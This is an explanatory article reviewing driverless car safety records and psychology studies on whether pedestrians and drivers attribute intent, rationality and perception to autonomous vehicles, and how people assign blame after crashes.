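Waymo counts its own miles and its staff write most of the analyses, so it has the opportunity and a reason to make its results look good. But it must report its crashes to the regulator, which publishes them, and it would be difficult to produce an advantage this large by choosing a favorable method. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than average drivers do. This conclusion doesn't apply to other companies. Outsiders know much less about Tesla. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that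 redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on.

### Fewer crashes, odder mistakes

Human drivers and driverless cars mostly fail for different reasons. People crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A driverless car is never drunk, tired or distracted, and its typical mistake is to misinterpret a scene that any attentive driver would understand. This is why a car that injures far fewer pedestrians than people do can still drive past a row of cones into a construction zone.

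In an invented example, people have 100 crashes over some distance, 99 from lapses and 1 from misunderstanding the scene. Driverless cars covering the same distance have 5 crashes from lapses and 10 from misunderstanding. They have 85% fewer crashes overall, but ten times as many from misunderstanding, the kind that looks absurd.

The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it doesn't necessarily drive better than a sober, attentive person, let alone in every situation. Crash rates also include crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether a good driver could have avoided them. One such crash happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, according to IBTimes UK.

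Many of the odd mistakes never appear in crash statistics. Waymo knew of no collision in the school-bus cases. Its cars could still detect people around the bus, but luck may also have played a part, since a child doesn't run out in front of every car that passes a school bus. A fleet can repeat a dangerous mistake many times before anyone gets hurt, which is a reason to track violations as well as crashes.

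Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Two Waymo cars misjudged a towed pickup within minutes of each other, whereas a second human driver would probably have judged it correctly. Seven cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. A software update can spread a new fault to thousands of cars, as happened with the school buses, but it can also spread a repair. Waymo installed the school-bus fix across its fleet of about 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than a driving school could retrain that many people.

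## Experiments on whether people see intent and rationality in driverless cars

A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a driverless car has to predict what it will do from how it looks and moves. If a car has a human driver, she can assume that the driver doesn't want to hit her and will act accordingly. Researchers have tested whether people think about driverless cars in the same way.

### The intentional stance

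The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

The pedestrian at the crossing is in plain view, so she reasons that the car ought to believe someone is waiting and ought to want to reach its destination without hitting anyone. A rational agent with that belief and desire would brake, so she predicts that the car will.

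Dennett described two other stances. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, for example to predict how far a car will slide on ice. One who takes the design stance assumes a thing will do what its makers built it to do, such as switch on its headlights at dusk.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019) point out in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that the intentional stance is more useful for some things than for others. Anyone who knows how thermostats work can predict what one will do without saying that it wants the room to be warmer. But Dennett thought that a chess computer's moves were practically impossible to predict without the intentional stance. For most pedestrians, a driverless car is probably closer to the chess computer, because they know little about how its software works.

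Dennett treated beliefs and desires as tools for prediction, so an observer can take the intentional stance toward a car without thinking that it really has them. He also declined to define rationality, which makes it harder to test whether people expect a car to be rational.

### The same behaviour with and without a driver

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people photographs of a car in eight traffic situations, each with a short description. They recruited most of the participants on a Swedish university campus. Four situations concerned giving way to people such as pedestrians, two involved another car in a car park, and two concerned the car's charge level. Half the behaviours were positive and half negative.

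Twenty-six people saw pictures of a car with a man at the wheel, and 23 saw almost identical pictures with nobody in the driver's seat. Both groups rated how intentional the car's behaviour was on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, such as a conscious goal or an uncontrollable event.

| | With a driver | Without a driver |
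|---|---|---|
| Intentionality, all behaviours | 4.32 | 4.42 |
| Intentionality, negative behaviours | 2.97 | 3.71 |
| Agreement about intentionality | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Agreement about a conscious goal as the cause | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Agreement about something in the surroundings as the cause | 0.64 | −0.10 |

On average, people judged the driverless car's behaviour to be about as intentional as the human-driven car's, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The true average for the driverless car could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a point lower to half a point higher than for the human-driven car. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent when each person gave eight.

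Negative behaviours seemed more intentional when the car had no driver, though the difference was fairly small (0.37 standard deviations). People may blame a driver's failure to give way on a lapse, such as not looking, but assume that a machine only does what somebody programmed it to do. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The two groups also rated the possible causes similarly, with only three significant differences in 56 comparisons (seven causes for each of eight behaviours). Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold. However, the groups differed by 1.18 standard deviations on whether a conscious goal explained one of the negative behaviours, which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance.

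People disagreed more about the driverless car. The agreement scores in the table describe how reliable a whole group's average is, so they make individuals look more alike than they were. If A is the score for a group of k people, the score for a single person is

r = A / (k − (k − 1)A).

With 26 and 22 people, this gives about 0.48 for the car with a driver and 0.15 for the car without one. People's views of the driverless car therefore differed greatly, even though the averages were similar. This matters at a crossing because each pedestrian acts on her own view.

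Only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they noticed that the car had no driver. Anyone who missed this was in effect rating an ordinary car, which would have brought the two averages closer together.

### Explaining what a car did

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked people to explain a car's behaviour in their own words. The study used 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road.

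In the first part of the experiment, 54 people each watched seven animations. They described what the blue car did and then explained it in three ways. A teleological explanation gives the purpose of the action (the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross). A mechanistic explanation gives the events or conditions that led to it (the car stopped because pedestrians were waiting). A counterfactual explanation describes how things could have gone differently (the car would have driven on if there had been no pedestrians).

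The researchers then recruited 382 other people to judge the 986 usable explanations. Each judge read 13 explanations of one animation and rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each one was. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score. The judges also rated how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car.

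The table shows how much better the teleological and mechanistic explanations did than the counterfactual ones. The coefficient β is the estimated advantage, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation the writer was asked for | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | β = 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | β = 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | β = 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | β = 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

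These advantages are small, and the teleological explanations did no better than the mechanistic ones. The counterfactual explanations may also have done worse because their writers were told to describe changes that would make the car act differently, while the judges rated the results as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. A response could follow the writers' instructions well and still get a low rating from the judges.

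The judges' own ratings of purpose are better evidence. The judges preferred explanations that seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever kind of explanation the writers were trying to give. Perceived purpose was also the best predictor of quality in the researchers' statistical model, and removing it worsened the model's fit the most. The Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without references to road layout or traffic laws, and 14,108 without references to other road users.

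Purpose leads by less than this ranking suggests. Its simple correlation with the three quality ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for references to road layout or traffic laws. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in ratings.

Writers also mentioned purposes when the researchers asked only for a description. Of 361 descriptions, 38% contained a phrase such as "in order to" or "to let". However, the researchers had told the writers the car's destination beforehand and called it the car's goal, so the study can't show that people would have thought of the car as having a goal without that prompt. But many writers also added purposes of their own, such as letting pedestrians cross.

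### "Car" and "self-driving car"

Half the writers read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". The wording made no significant difference to how highly the judges rated the explanations (p = 0.44) or how much purpose they found in them (p = 0.40). The Bayes factor was 0.02 for both, which means the data were about 50 times more likely if the wording made no difference than if it did.

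Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people don't hesitate to describe driverless cars in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The result supports this for the people who wrote the explanations. It doesn't show whether the judges would accept a purpose more readily for a human driver than for a machine, because the questions put to them always used the term "self-driving car". The word "car" also only weakly suggests a human driver, particularly in an animation seen from above.

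### Datteri's objection

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that a pedestrian may believe an approaching car wants to avoid hitting her without expecting it to stop. She may think that only people are rational and that a machine can fail to act on its own desires, so she might still wait on the kerb.

An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance attributes mental states to a system and assumes that it will act rationally on them. Datteri, a philosopher at the University of Milano-Bicocca, thinks that most research on the intentional stance towards robots measures only the attribution of mental states and overlooks the assumption of rationality.

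His main example is a questionnaire by Marchesi and colleagues with 34 picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. In one story, the robot leans towards its opponent's cards during a game. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Someone who chooses the first description attributes a desire to the robot, but doesn't say whether the robot generally does what would best satisfy its desires.

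### Rationality without a mind, and a mind without rationality

Datteri's objection works only if people can attribute mental states without attributing rationality. He argues that they can, and that they can also do the reverse.

To show that people can assume rationality without a mind, he uses the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis. The analyst specifies the system's goal, models its environment using only features the system has access to, and makes minimal assumptions about the system's limits. The analyst then works out the best possible behaviour under those conditions, compares it with what the system actually does, and revises the model if necessary.

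For a driverless car, the goal might be to reach a destination without hitting anyone. The environment includes the road and the people its sensors can detect. The car's limits include its braking and reaction time, which give a stopping distance of about 14 m at 40 km/h. The analysis predicts that the car will stop in time for someone who steps out 20 m ahead, but not for someone 8 m ahead. It doesn't require the car to have beliefs or desires, just as a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature without wanting to.

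Datteri describes an observer who connects mental states to actions by fixed rules, to show that people can attribute mental states to something without assuming it is rational. Suppose two pedestrians both think that a car wants to avoid hurting people and knows when someone is near the road. The first expects the car to do whatever is most sensible. The second has noticed that such cars stop whenever a person stands near the kerb, and expects them to follow that rule. Both expect the car to stop at a crossing, but if a man is standing at a bus stop with his back to the road, the first expects the car to drive on carefully and the second expects it to stop.

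Datteri suggests that ordinary people may well see robots in the second way, as machines that have something like beliefs and desires but work mechanically. He presents this as a question for experiments. A similar choice comes up with language models. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) argues that social science methods can help decide when a model's strange behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

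### How far the objection applies to the two experiments

Datteri doesn't discuss either of the experiments on cars, but his objection applies to the one by Petrovych and colleagues. Their participants rated whether an action was intentional and what caused it, but didn't have to predict what the car would do next. The ratings can't show whether a car that deliberately fails to give way is acting irrationally on a desire to protect people or rationally on a desire to save time.

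A year later, two of the three researchers, Thellman and Ziemke, made a related criticism. They listed their own car study among those that hadn't measured how people's theories about robots affect their predictions, which they argued was the central question about the intentional stance.

The objection applies less to the experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues. "It stopped in order to let her cross" explains the stop only if stopping is a sensible way of letting someone cross, so a person who gives or accepts this explanation assumes at least some rationality. This is close to Dennett's view, in which the observer looks for beliefs and desires that would make an action rational.

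It's much easier to find a purpose for an action after seeing it than to predict the action. Someone who watched a Waymo car slow down for flood water and then drive into it could say that the car wanted to finish its trip, even though they might have expected it to turn round. In the animations, the blue car always did something a competent driver might do, so the experiment included no clear case of a car acting against its goal. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether teleological explanations help people predict what a car will do.

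Datteri notes a further difficulty with his argument in a footnote. An observer can make almost any irrational action look rational by attributing different beliefs to the agent. If a car fails to stop, a pedestrian may decide that it didn't detect her and still assume that it acts sensibly on what it does detect. A test of whether people expect a car to act rationally therefore has to control what they think it has detected.

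### What infants expect of a moving ball

Datteri points to a 1995 experiment as a possible model for new research. Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-old infants a ball moving from one place to another. One group saw the ball take a curved path around an obstacle, and the other saw it take the same path with the obstacle behind the ball instead of in its way.

The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants who had watched the ball avoid it were more surprised when the ball took the curved path than when it went straight. They had seen the curved path many times and had never seen the straight one, so they can't just have expected the ball to repeat its earlier path. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route to its goal.

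Datteri thinks that this experiment tests both parts of the intentional stance, but his own distinction gives a reason to doubt it. Infants could expect the ball to move efficiently without attributing beliefs or desires to it, just as Anderson's method assumes efficiency without attributing them. The experiment is good evidence that infants expect a simple kind of rationality but weaker evidence that they see a mind. A study of driverless cars would have to measure whether people expect rationality separately from whether they see a mind.

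### A study that could answer the objection

Such a study could use virtual reality. Participants would stand at a kerb while a car approached. Half would see a driver in the car, and the rest would see an empty driver's seat. The researchers would check that everyone had noticed whether there was a driver. To control what participants think the car has detected, the driverless car would turn on a light when it detected them, and the human driver would look straight at them.

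The scene would freeze before the car braked or drove on. Participants would then estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it would stop. In some scenes the crossing would be open, and in others a fence would keep the participant off the road, so stopping would serve no purpose. At the end, participants would say whether they thought the car, or its driver, wanted to avoid hurting them. The table shows the answers expected from people with different views of the driverless car.

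| What the participant thinks of the car | Open crossing | Behind a fence | Does it want to avoid hurting you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has desires and acts rationally on them | Will stop | Will drive on | Yes |
| Has desires but stops for anyone near the kerb | Will stop | Will stop | Yes |
| Has desires but often fails to act on them | Unsure | Unsure | Yes |
| Has no desires but suits its actions to its task | Will stop | Will drive on | No |

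Only the first row describes the full intentional stance. A questionnaire about desires couldn't distinguish the first three rows, and predictions alone couldn't distinguish the first from the last. Someone with a more refined rule, such as "it stops for anyone who can reach the road", would still look like someone who expects the car to be rational. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need unfamiliar scenes for which few people have a rule ready.

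Researchers could also adapt the infant experiment. One group would watch the car swerve around a parked van, and another would see the same swerve with the van out of the way. Both groups would then predict the car's path along an empty road. If the first group expected the car to drive straight and the second expected it to swerve, people must be judging the car's rationality from how it drives.

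The study would have to be larger than the one by Petrovych and colleagues. Suppose that individual predictions vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between cars with and without a driver. At the usual 5% threshold, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/10)² ≈ 98 people.

People's behaviour is a useful check on what they say. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, put 30 people in virtual reality with an automated car that slowed either to let them cross or because of traffic ahead. They recorded how often and how soon people started to cross, and how often the car hit them. Someone who steps out in front of a car that is slowing for other traffic may have misjudged its intention. However, people may take more risks in virtual reality than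 on a real street, because a virtual collision doesn't hurt.

Researchers have measured more directly how much rationality people expect in games against language models. In one game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the highest permitted number is 100, the target can't exceed 67, so choosing more than that makes no sense. If everyone realises this, choosing more than 44 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero. Choosing zero is wise only if the other players will also choose very low numbers.

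*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who chose zero did so because they expected the models to choose zero. Six of these people thought the models could reason, and four expected them to cooperate. These numbers are very small and the game has nothing to do with traffic, but the method distinguishes expecting rationality from expecting goodwill, and a pedestrian may rely on both.

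### Ratings of mind across robots, chatbots and cars

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the US to rate 14 AI systems, including a driverless car, and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each person saw short descriptions and pictures of 13 of the 26.

The ratings ran from 0 to 100 and covered four capacities: to plan and act (agency), to feel (experience), to do right or wrong (moral agency), and to be treated rightly or wrongly (moral patiency).

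| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.85 | Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 4.86 | Jennie: 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.20 | Tesla with Full Self-Driving: 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.41 | Jennie: 35.92 | 95.39 |

People rated the Tesla among the AI systems with the most agency, at about the level of a chicken. They thought it had very little capacity to feel, but they rated its moral agency higher than any other AI system's and about the same as a chimpanzee's.

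The risk of serious harm may explain this better than any belief that the car has a sophisticated mind. Cicero, which plays a board game and can't physically injure anyone, had the highest rating for agency but one of the lowest for moral agency. Participants also read that the car drives "with human supervision", so they were rating a driver-assistance system, and people might rate a driverless taxi differently.

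One of the two questions about agency was how far each entity could "exercise self-control", which involves acting on one's goals despite other impulses. This comes close to the half of the intentional stance that Datteri says is missing. The other question was about making plans and working towards goals. The researchers averaged the two answers, so we can't tell from the published agency scores whether people thought the car had goals but doubted that it would act on them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses the same two questions about chatbots and other generative AI, and also averages the answers.

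These ratings seem to conflict with the Swedish results, in which people judged a car's behaviour about equally intentional with or without a driver, but the participants answered different questions. The Swedish participants judged particular actions in traffic, while Ladak and colleagues asked what a car is capable of in general. People can call a particular action deliberate and still think the car has very little mind. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar reluctance about AI in general. Of all the abilities in its survey, people rated AI agents lowest on acting with purpose and intent, with answers split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neither.

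Simply describing an AI system as autonomous or sentient can also lead people to see more of a mind in it, according to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). In one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), the description of an autonomous assistant mentioned its inner goals and motivations, so it is hard to tell whether people inferred a mind from the assistant's autonomy or from those words.

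Hardin (2026) points out in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that the voice assistant in a driverless car is separate from the software that drives it. Passengers may confuse the two and wrongly conclude from a sensible conversation with the assistant that the car drives just as sensibly.

### Whether people mean it literally

People who say that a car "wanted" to let someone cross may not mean it literally. Gyevnar and colleagues compare such remarks to complaining that a laptop won't talk to the printer. Thellman and Ziemke give the example of Donald Duck, whose behaviour viewers attribute to anger although they know a cartoon character feels nothing.

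Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, calls for research into what people really believe about robots' mental states. People who say that a car "wants" something can mean different things. One person may believe the car really has a desire, while another uses the word as a loose name for a state of its software. A third may be speaking as if in a story, and a fourth may use the word only because it helps to predict what the car will do. Others may never have thought about whether the car really has desires.

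The very low ratings for experience suggest that most people don't mean "want" in the human sense, in which getting what you want can feel good. They may still mean it literally, in a sense that doesn't involve feeling. In the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, a corporation also scored high on agency and low on experience, and people often say that a company wants to raise its prices.

Asking people directly may not show whether they see intent in a driverless car, because their stated opinions can differ from how they think in the moment. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* describes how people intuitively treat robots as if they had minds, but often call them programmed machines when asked. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* adds that indirect measures, including people's predictions of behaviour, often don't match what they say about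 a robot's mind.

Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that believing a robot has mental states makes people better or worse at predicting its behaviour. If such a belief makes no difference, a pedestrian who thinks the car really wants to spare her should make the same decision at the kerb as one who says so only as a figure of speech, as long as both expect it to stop. Literal belief may matter more after a crash, when people have to decide whether the car itself can be blamed.

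## What people believe a driverless car can see, and whom they blame when it fails

A pedestrian may correctly believe that a driverless car will stop for anyone it detects on a crossing, and still step out in front of one that hasn't detected her. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that people can make sense of a robot's behaviour only if they can judge what information it has about its surroundings, and that most people don't understand how robots perceive.

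A pedestrian can use her own eyesight to judge whether a human driver can see her. If the street is bright enough for her to see well, the driver can probably see her too. The same reasoning can make her underestimate or overestimate what a driverless car sees. On a dark road, she may think the car can't see her when its lidar can. If she wears reflective strips, she will expect to be easy to see, but two of the three cars in the IIHS night tests didn't slow down at all for a dummy wearing them.

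### Guessing what a robot has seen

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested 155 people's guesses about a humanoid robot's senses. Participants watched videos in which an experimenter put a ball in one of two containers, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before it moved, to show where they expected it to point.

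With an opaque curtain, 11 of 13 participants expected the robot to point to the old location, as a person would. With a transparent curtain, only 6 of 10 expected it to point to the new location, which is no better than chance. People seemed fairly sure that the robot didn't have superhuman sight, but unsure whether it could see as well as they could. These numbers are small because more than half of the 60 participants didn't look at either arm in time.

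In a further experiment, the robot either saw through the opaque curtain or failed to see through the transparent one, and people got better at predicting its choice by watching it. They were right 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second and about 70% after that. Telling people in advance what the robot could see helped less. Those who were told were right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who got no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

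Someone who lives among driverless taxis can also learn by watching them, but this is harder. The robot in the videos had the same odd vision on every trial, while a car's failures are rare and depend on things like clothing and light. A pedestrian who has watched a hundred cars stop for people has learnt that they usually stop, but little about when they don't.

### How well drivers think a car reads altered signs

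Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, asked a similar question about drivers and road signs. They recruited 230 people online in the US and excluded 64, including 14 without a driving licence and 34 whom they suspected of using software to fill in the survey. The remaining 166 had been driving for 16 years on average.

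The researchers took two pictures of each of 11 types of sign, such as stop, yield and speed limit. They made three altered versions of each picture, for a total of 88 images including the originals. The first version had barely visible digital noise calculated to mislead a neural network. The second had a visible alteration of the kind an attacker could put on a real sign. In the third, they scrambled the pixels so that neither a person nor a machine should be able to read the sign.

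Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each image, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For a stop sign, one statement was "I think this image shows a 'stop' sign", and the other was that "current AI technology" would classify it as one. The researchers didn't tell participants that any images had been altered.

People rated themselves slightly above the AI, at 5.33 against 5.18, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Whether they were rating themselves or the AI accounted for less than 1% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings (partial eta squared < 0.01). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of 11 signs as 11 independent cases, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

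| Version of the sign | How it looks to a person | Mean rating, self and AI combined |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Normal | 6.16 |
| Faint digital noise | Almost identical to the original | 6.16 |
| Visible alteration | Changed but readable | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | Unreadable | 2.54 |

The means in the table combine people's ratings for themselves and for the AI. The gap between the two didn't differ significantly across versions, so the AI's rating on the attacked signs must have been about 6.1. Because the AI should fail on every attacked image, Garcia and colleagues conclude that people overestimate AI and tend to trust it too much.

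That assumption is the study's weak point, because the researchers took the AI's expected accuracy of 0% from earlier papers on attacks and report no test of any model on their own images. When Wang and colleagues tested production cars, most altered signs failed to fool them. Someone who strongly agrees that current technology will read a visibly altered sign may therefore be closer to the truth than the researchers were. Faint noise is even less of a threat, since a camera may not pick it up.

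The more convincing result is that people rated visibly altered signs only 0.01 points lower than clean ones, even though a visible alteration raises the risk of an error on at least some cars. They seem to have judged whether they could read the sign themselves and assumed much the same of the car, as Thellman and Ziemke would predict. Ratings of signs with faint noise are weaker evidence for this, because participants may not have noticed the noise and nobody asked them whether they had.

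People also gave higher ratings, for themselves and for the AI, to signs they considered important for safety (partial eta squared 0.12). Garcia and colleagues see this as another misunderstanding, since a network processes every sign in the same way. But a network may well recognize stop signs better than roundabout signs if it was trained on more stop signs, so the belief could be correct even if the signs' importance for safety isn't the reason.

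### What this means for a driver who has to supervise

Someone using driver assistance has to catch the car's errors, which is easier if she can anticipate them. But if she can read a sign with tape on it, she has no obvious reason to suspect that the car can't.

Waiting to see what the car does is risky. Suppose it approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s². It should start braking 32 m before the line, so she can't notice a failure to brake before then. Even if she starts to react at that point, the car travels 21 m in the 1.5 seconds she takes to respond, and hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 14 m. She stops two or three metres past the line. Each extra second she spends wondering whether the car is about to brake adds 14 m.

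A driver may learn earlier that her car has missed a sign if the dashboard doesn't show it, but she has to look away from the road to check. Experience doesn't help much either, because a driver who has watched her car read thousands of unaltered signs correctly will trust it more when it reaches an altered one.

### Whether a car has noticed you

Pedestrians have the same problem from outside the car. According to *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), earlier research found that some pedestrians start looking at the windscreen when a car is about 25 m away. At 50 km/h, that gives them 1.8 seconds to look for a driver's face, which they won't find in a driverless car.

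This may matter less than it seems, because pedestrians mainly go by how a car moves. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) is a review of 620 publications on how driverless cars could signal to people outside. They note that in early trials, where a hidden person drove a car that looked empty, pedestrians could still use most of the usual cues, such as the car slowing or edging forward.

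These cues are easy to misread, however. In a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) found that a car's speed, its time to arrival and the way it has been moving, as well as its deceleration, influence whether pedestrians think it is stopping. A car may also slow for traffic ahead without having detected the pedestrian.

Designers have proposed light bars, text, projected crosswalks and even robotic eyes to show what the car intends to do. These displays seem to help only in some situations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), signals made no significant difference to whether 19 people crossed in front of an approaching car, but they did help when a stationary car was about to move. Without a signal, 14 people stopped crossing in front of it an average of 18.8 seconds into the test, about a second before it set off. With signals that it was about to accelerate, they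 stopped after 14.8 or 15.8 seconds, depending on the design. This makes sense because a stationary car has no movement for people to judge by.

Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review that found displays tend to do well in virtual reality, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. *eHMI for All* (2026) uses virtual reality to study how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers respond to the same displays. Researchers still disagree about whether cars need the displays.

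A light that means "I have detected you" could be dangerous. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the woman several seconds before it predicted that she would cross the car's path, so a detection light would have come on while the car was still driving towards her at full speed. Tran and colleagues found that researchers are converging on simple signals that show what the car will do next. These seem safer, though Tran and colleagues also warn that people may rely on displays too much.

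*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) examines cars that show pedestrians how confident the software is. Such a display might help when the software has partly recognised a pedestrian, but it can't show uncertainty about someone the software has missed completely.

Some cars on the road already carry signals for people outside them. Waymo has tried a display in the roof dome of its cars, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. The turquoise lights don't show whether the car has detected a pedestrian.

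### Blame when a driver and a car both err

After a crash, people have to judge what the car and the driver should have noticed. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five experiments on shared control. In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian while one driver controls it and a second watches and can intervene. Either driver can be a person or a machine.

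When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver. In the first two experiments, they rated the second driver's blame 64 and 58 points higher out of 100 than the main driver's. It made no reliable difference whether the second driver was a person or a machine.

In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When one driver was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the person more, whether the person was the main or the second driver.

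| Experiment | People in the analysis | Material | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic news articles | 2.6 |

The gap arises because people blame a machine less when there is a human in the car. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6, compared with 59.5 when a person was supervising it and 48.5 when it was supervising a person.

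This doesn't seem to be because people think machines are less capable. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, participants rated the person and the machine as equally competent, though they were rating general competence, not the ability to see a particular pedestrian in time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Semi-Autonomous Cars* suggests instead that the public doesn't yet see the car as an agent that can decide freely.

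Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers, and argue that national safety rules may have to make up for it. Their best sample, in the fifth experiment, gives this worry limited support, because the difference was only 2.6 points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.3). A real jury would also hear days of evidence about what the car and the driver could have done.

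*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports that people put most of the blame on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to prevent. A driver who fails to notice that the car has misread a sign could be blamed in the same way, though she may have had no reason to expect the error.

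People can hold a system partly responsible for a crash even if it only gives warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver with an AI warning system. When the car crashed with the system on, ratings of the driver's responsibility were 28 points lower on a 200-point scale than when it was off, and ratings of the AI's responsibility were 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher, so it got much more credit than blame. In a second study, 194 people read about a crash with a warning system that wasn't described as AI, and the researchers didn't find that responsibility was shared between driver and system in this way. Participants called both systems tools, so the label "AI" seems to matter even to people who don't think of the system as an agent.

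### Blame when the car drives alone

When no human driver shares the blame, people usually blame the car more than they would blame a person. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had people read about a human driver or an automated car making a mistake that led to a crash. Some situations were simple and others complex. In the second of two studies, some were novel, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

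The 198 participants in the first study blamed the automated car more than a human driver in both simple and complex situations. The 317 in the second blamed it more in novel and complex situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation affected blame more than who was driving. In the second study, average blame for both kinds of driver was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

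Franklin and colleagues had expected people to forgive a machine more readily in novel situations, which are harder for it. They also tested whether people blamed the car more because they expected more of it. Participants instead thought a mistake was more likely with a machine driving than with a human (5.35 against 5.02). But they gave these ratings after reading five stories in which the driver crashed, and their expectations explained only 1.4% of the variation in blame.

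Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found that people's judgments of a driverless car depend on the kind of difficulty it faces. They showed 206 people in the UK six traffic scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an advanced computer system and half that it was an experienced person, both described as having an "impeccable safety record".

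In five of the six scenarios, people blamed the computer more than the human driver. They blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus as the car went round it. The researchers suspected that participants expected an experienced driver to see the bus and guess that passengers might cross. The other scenarios were sudden, and people may have expected a computer to react faster.

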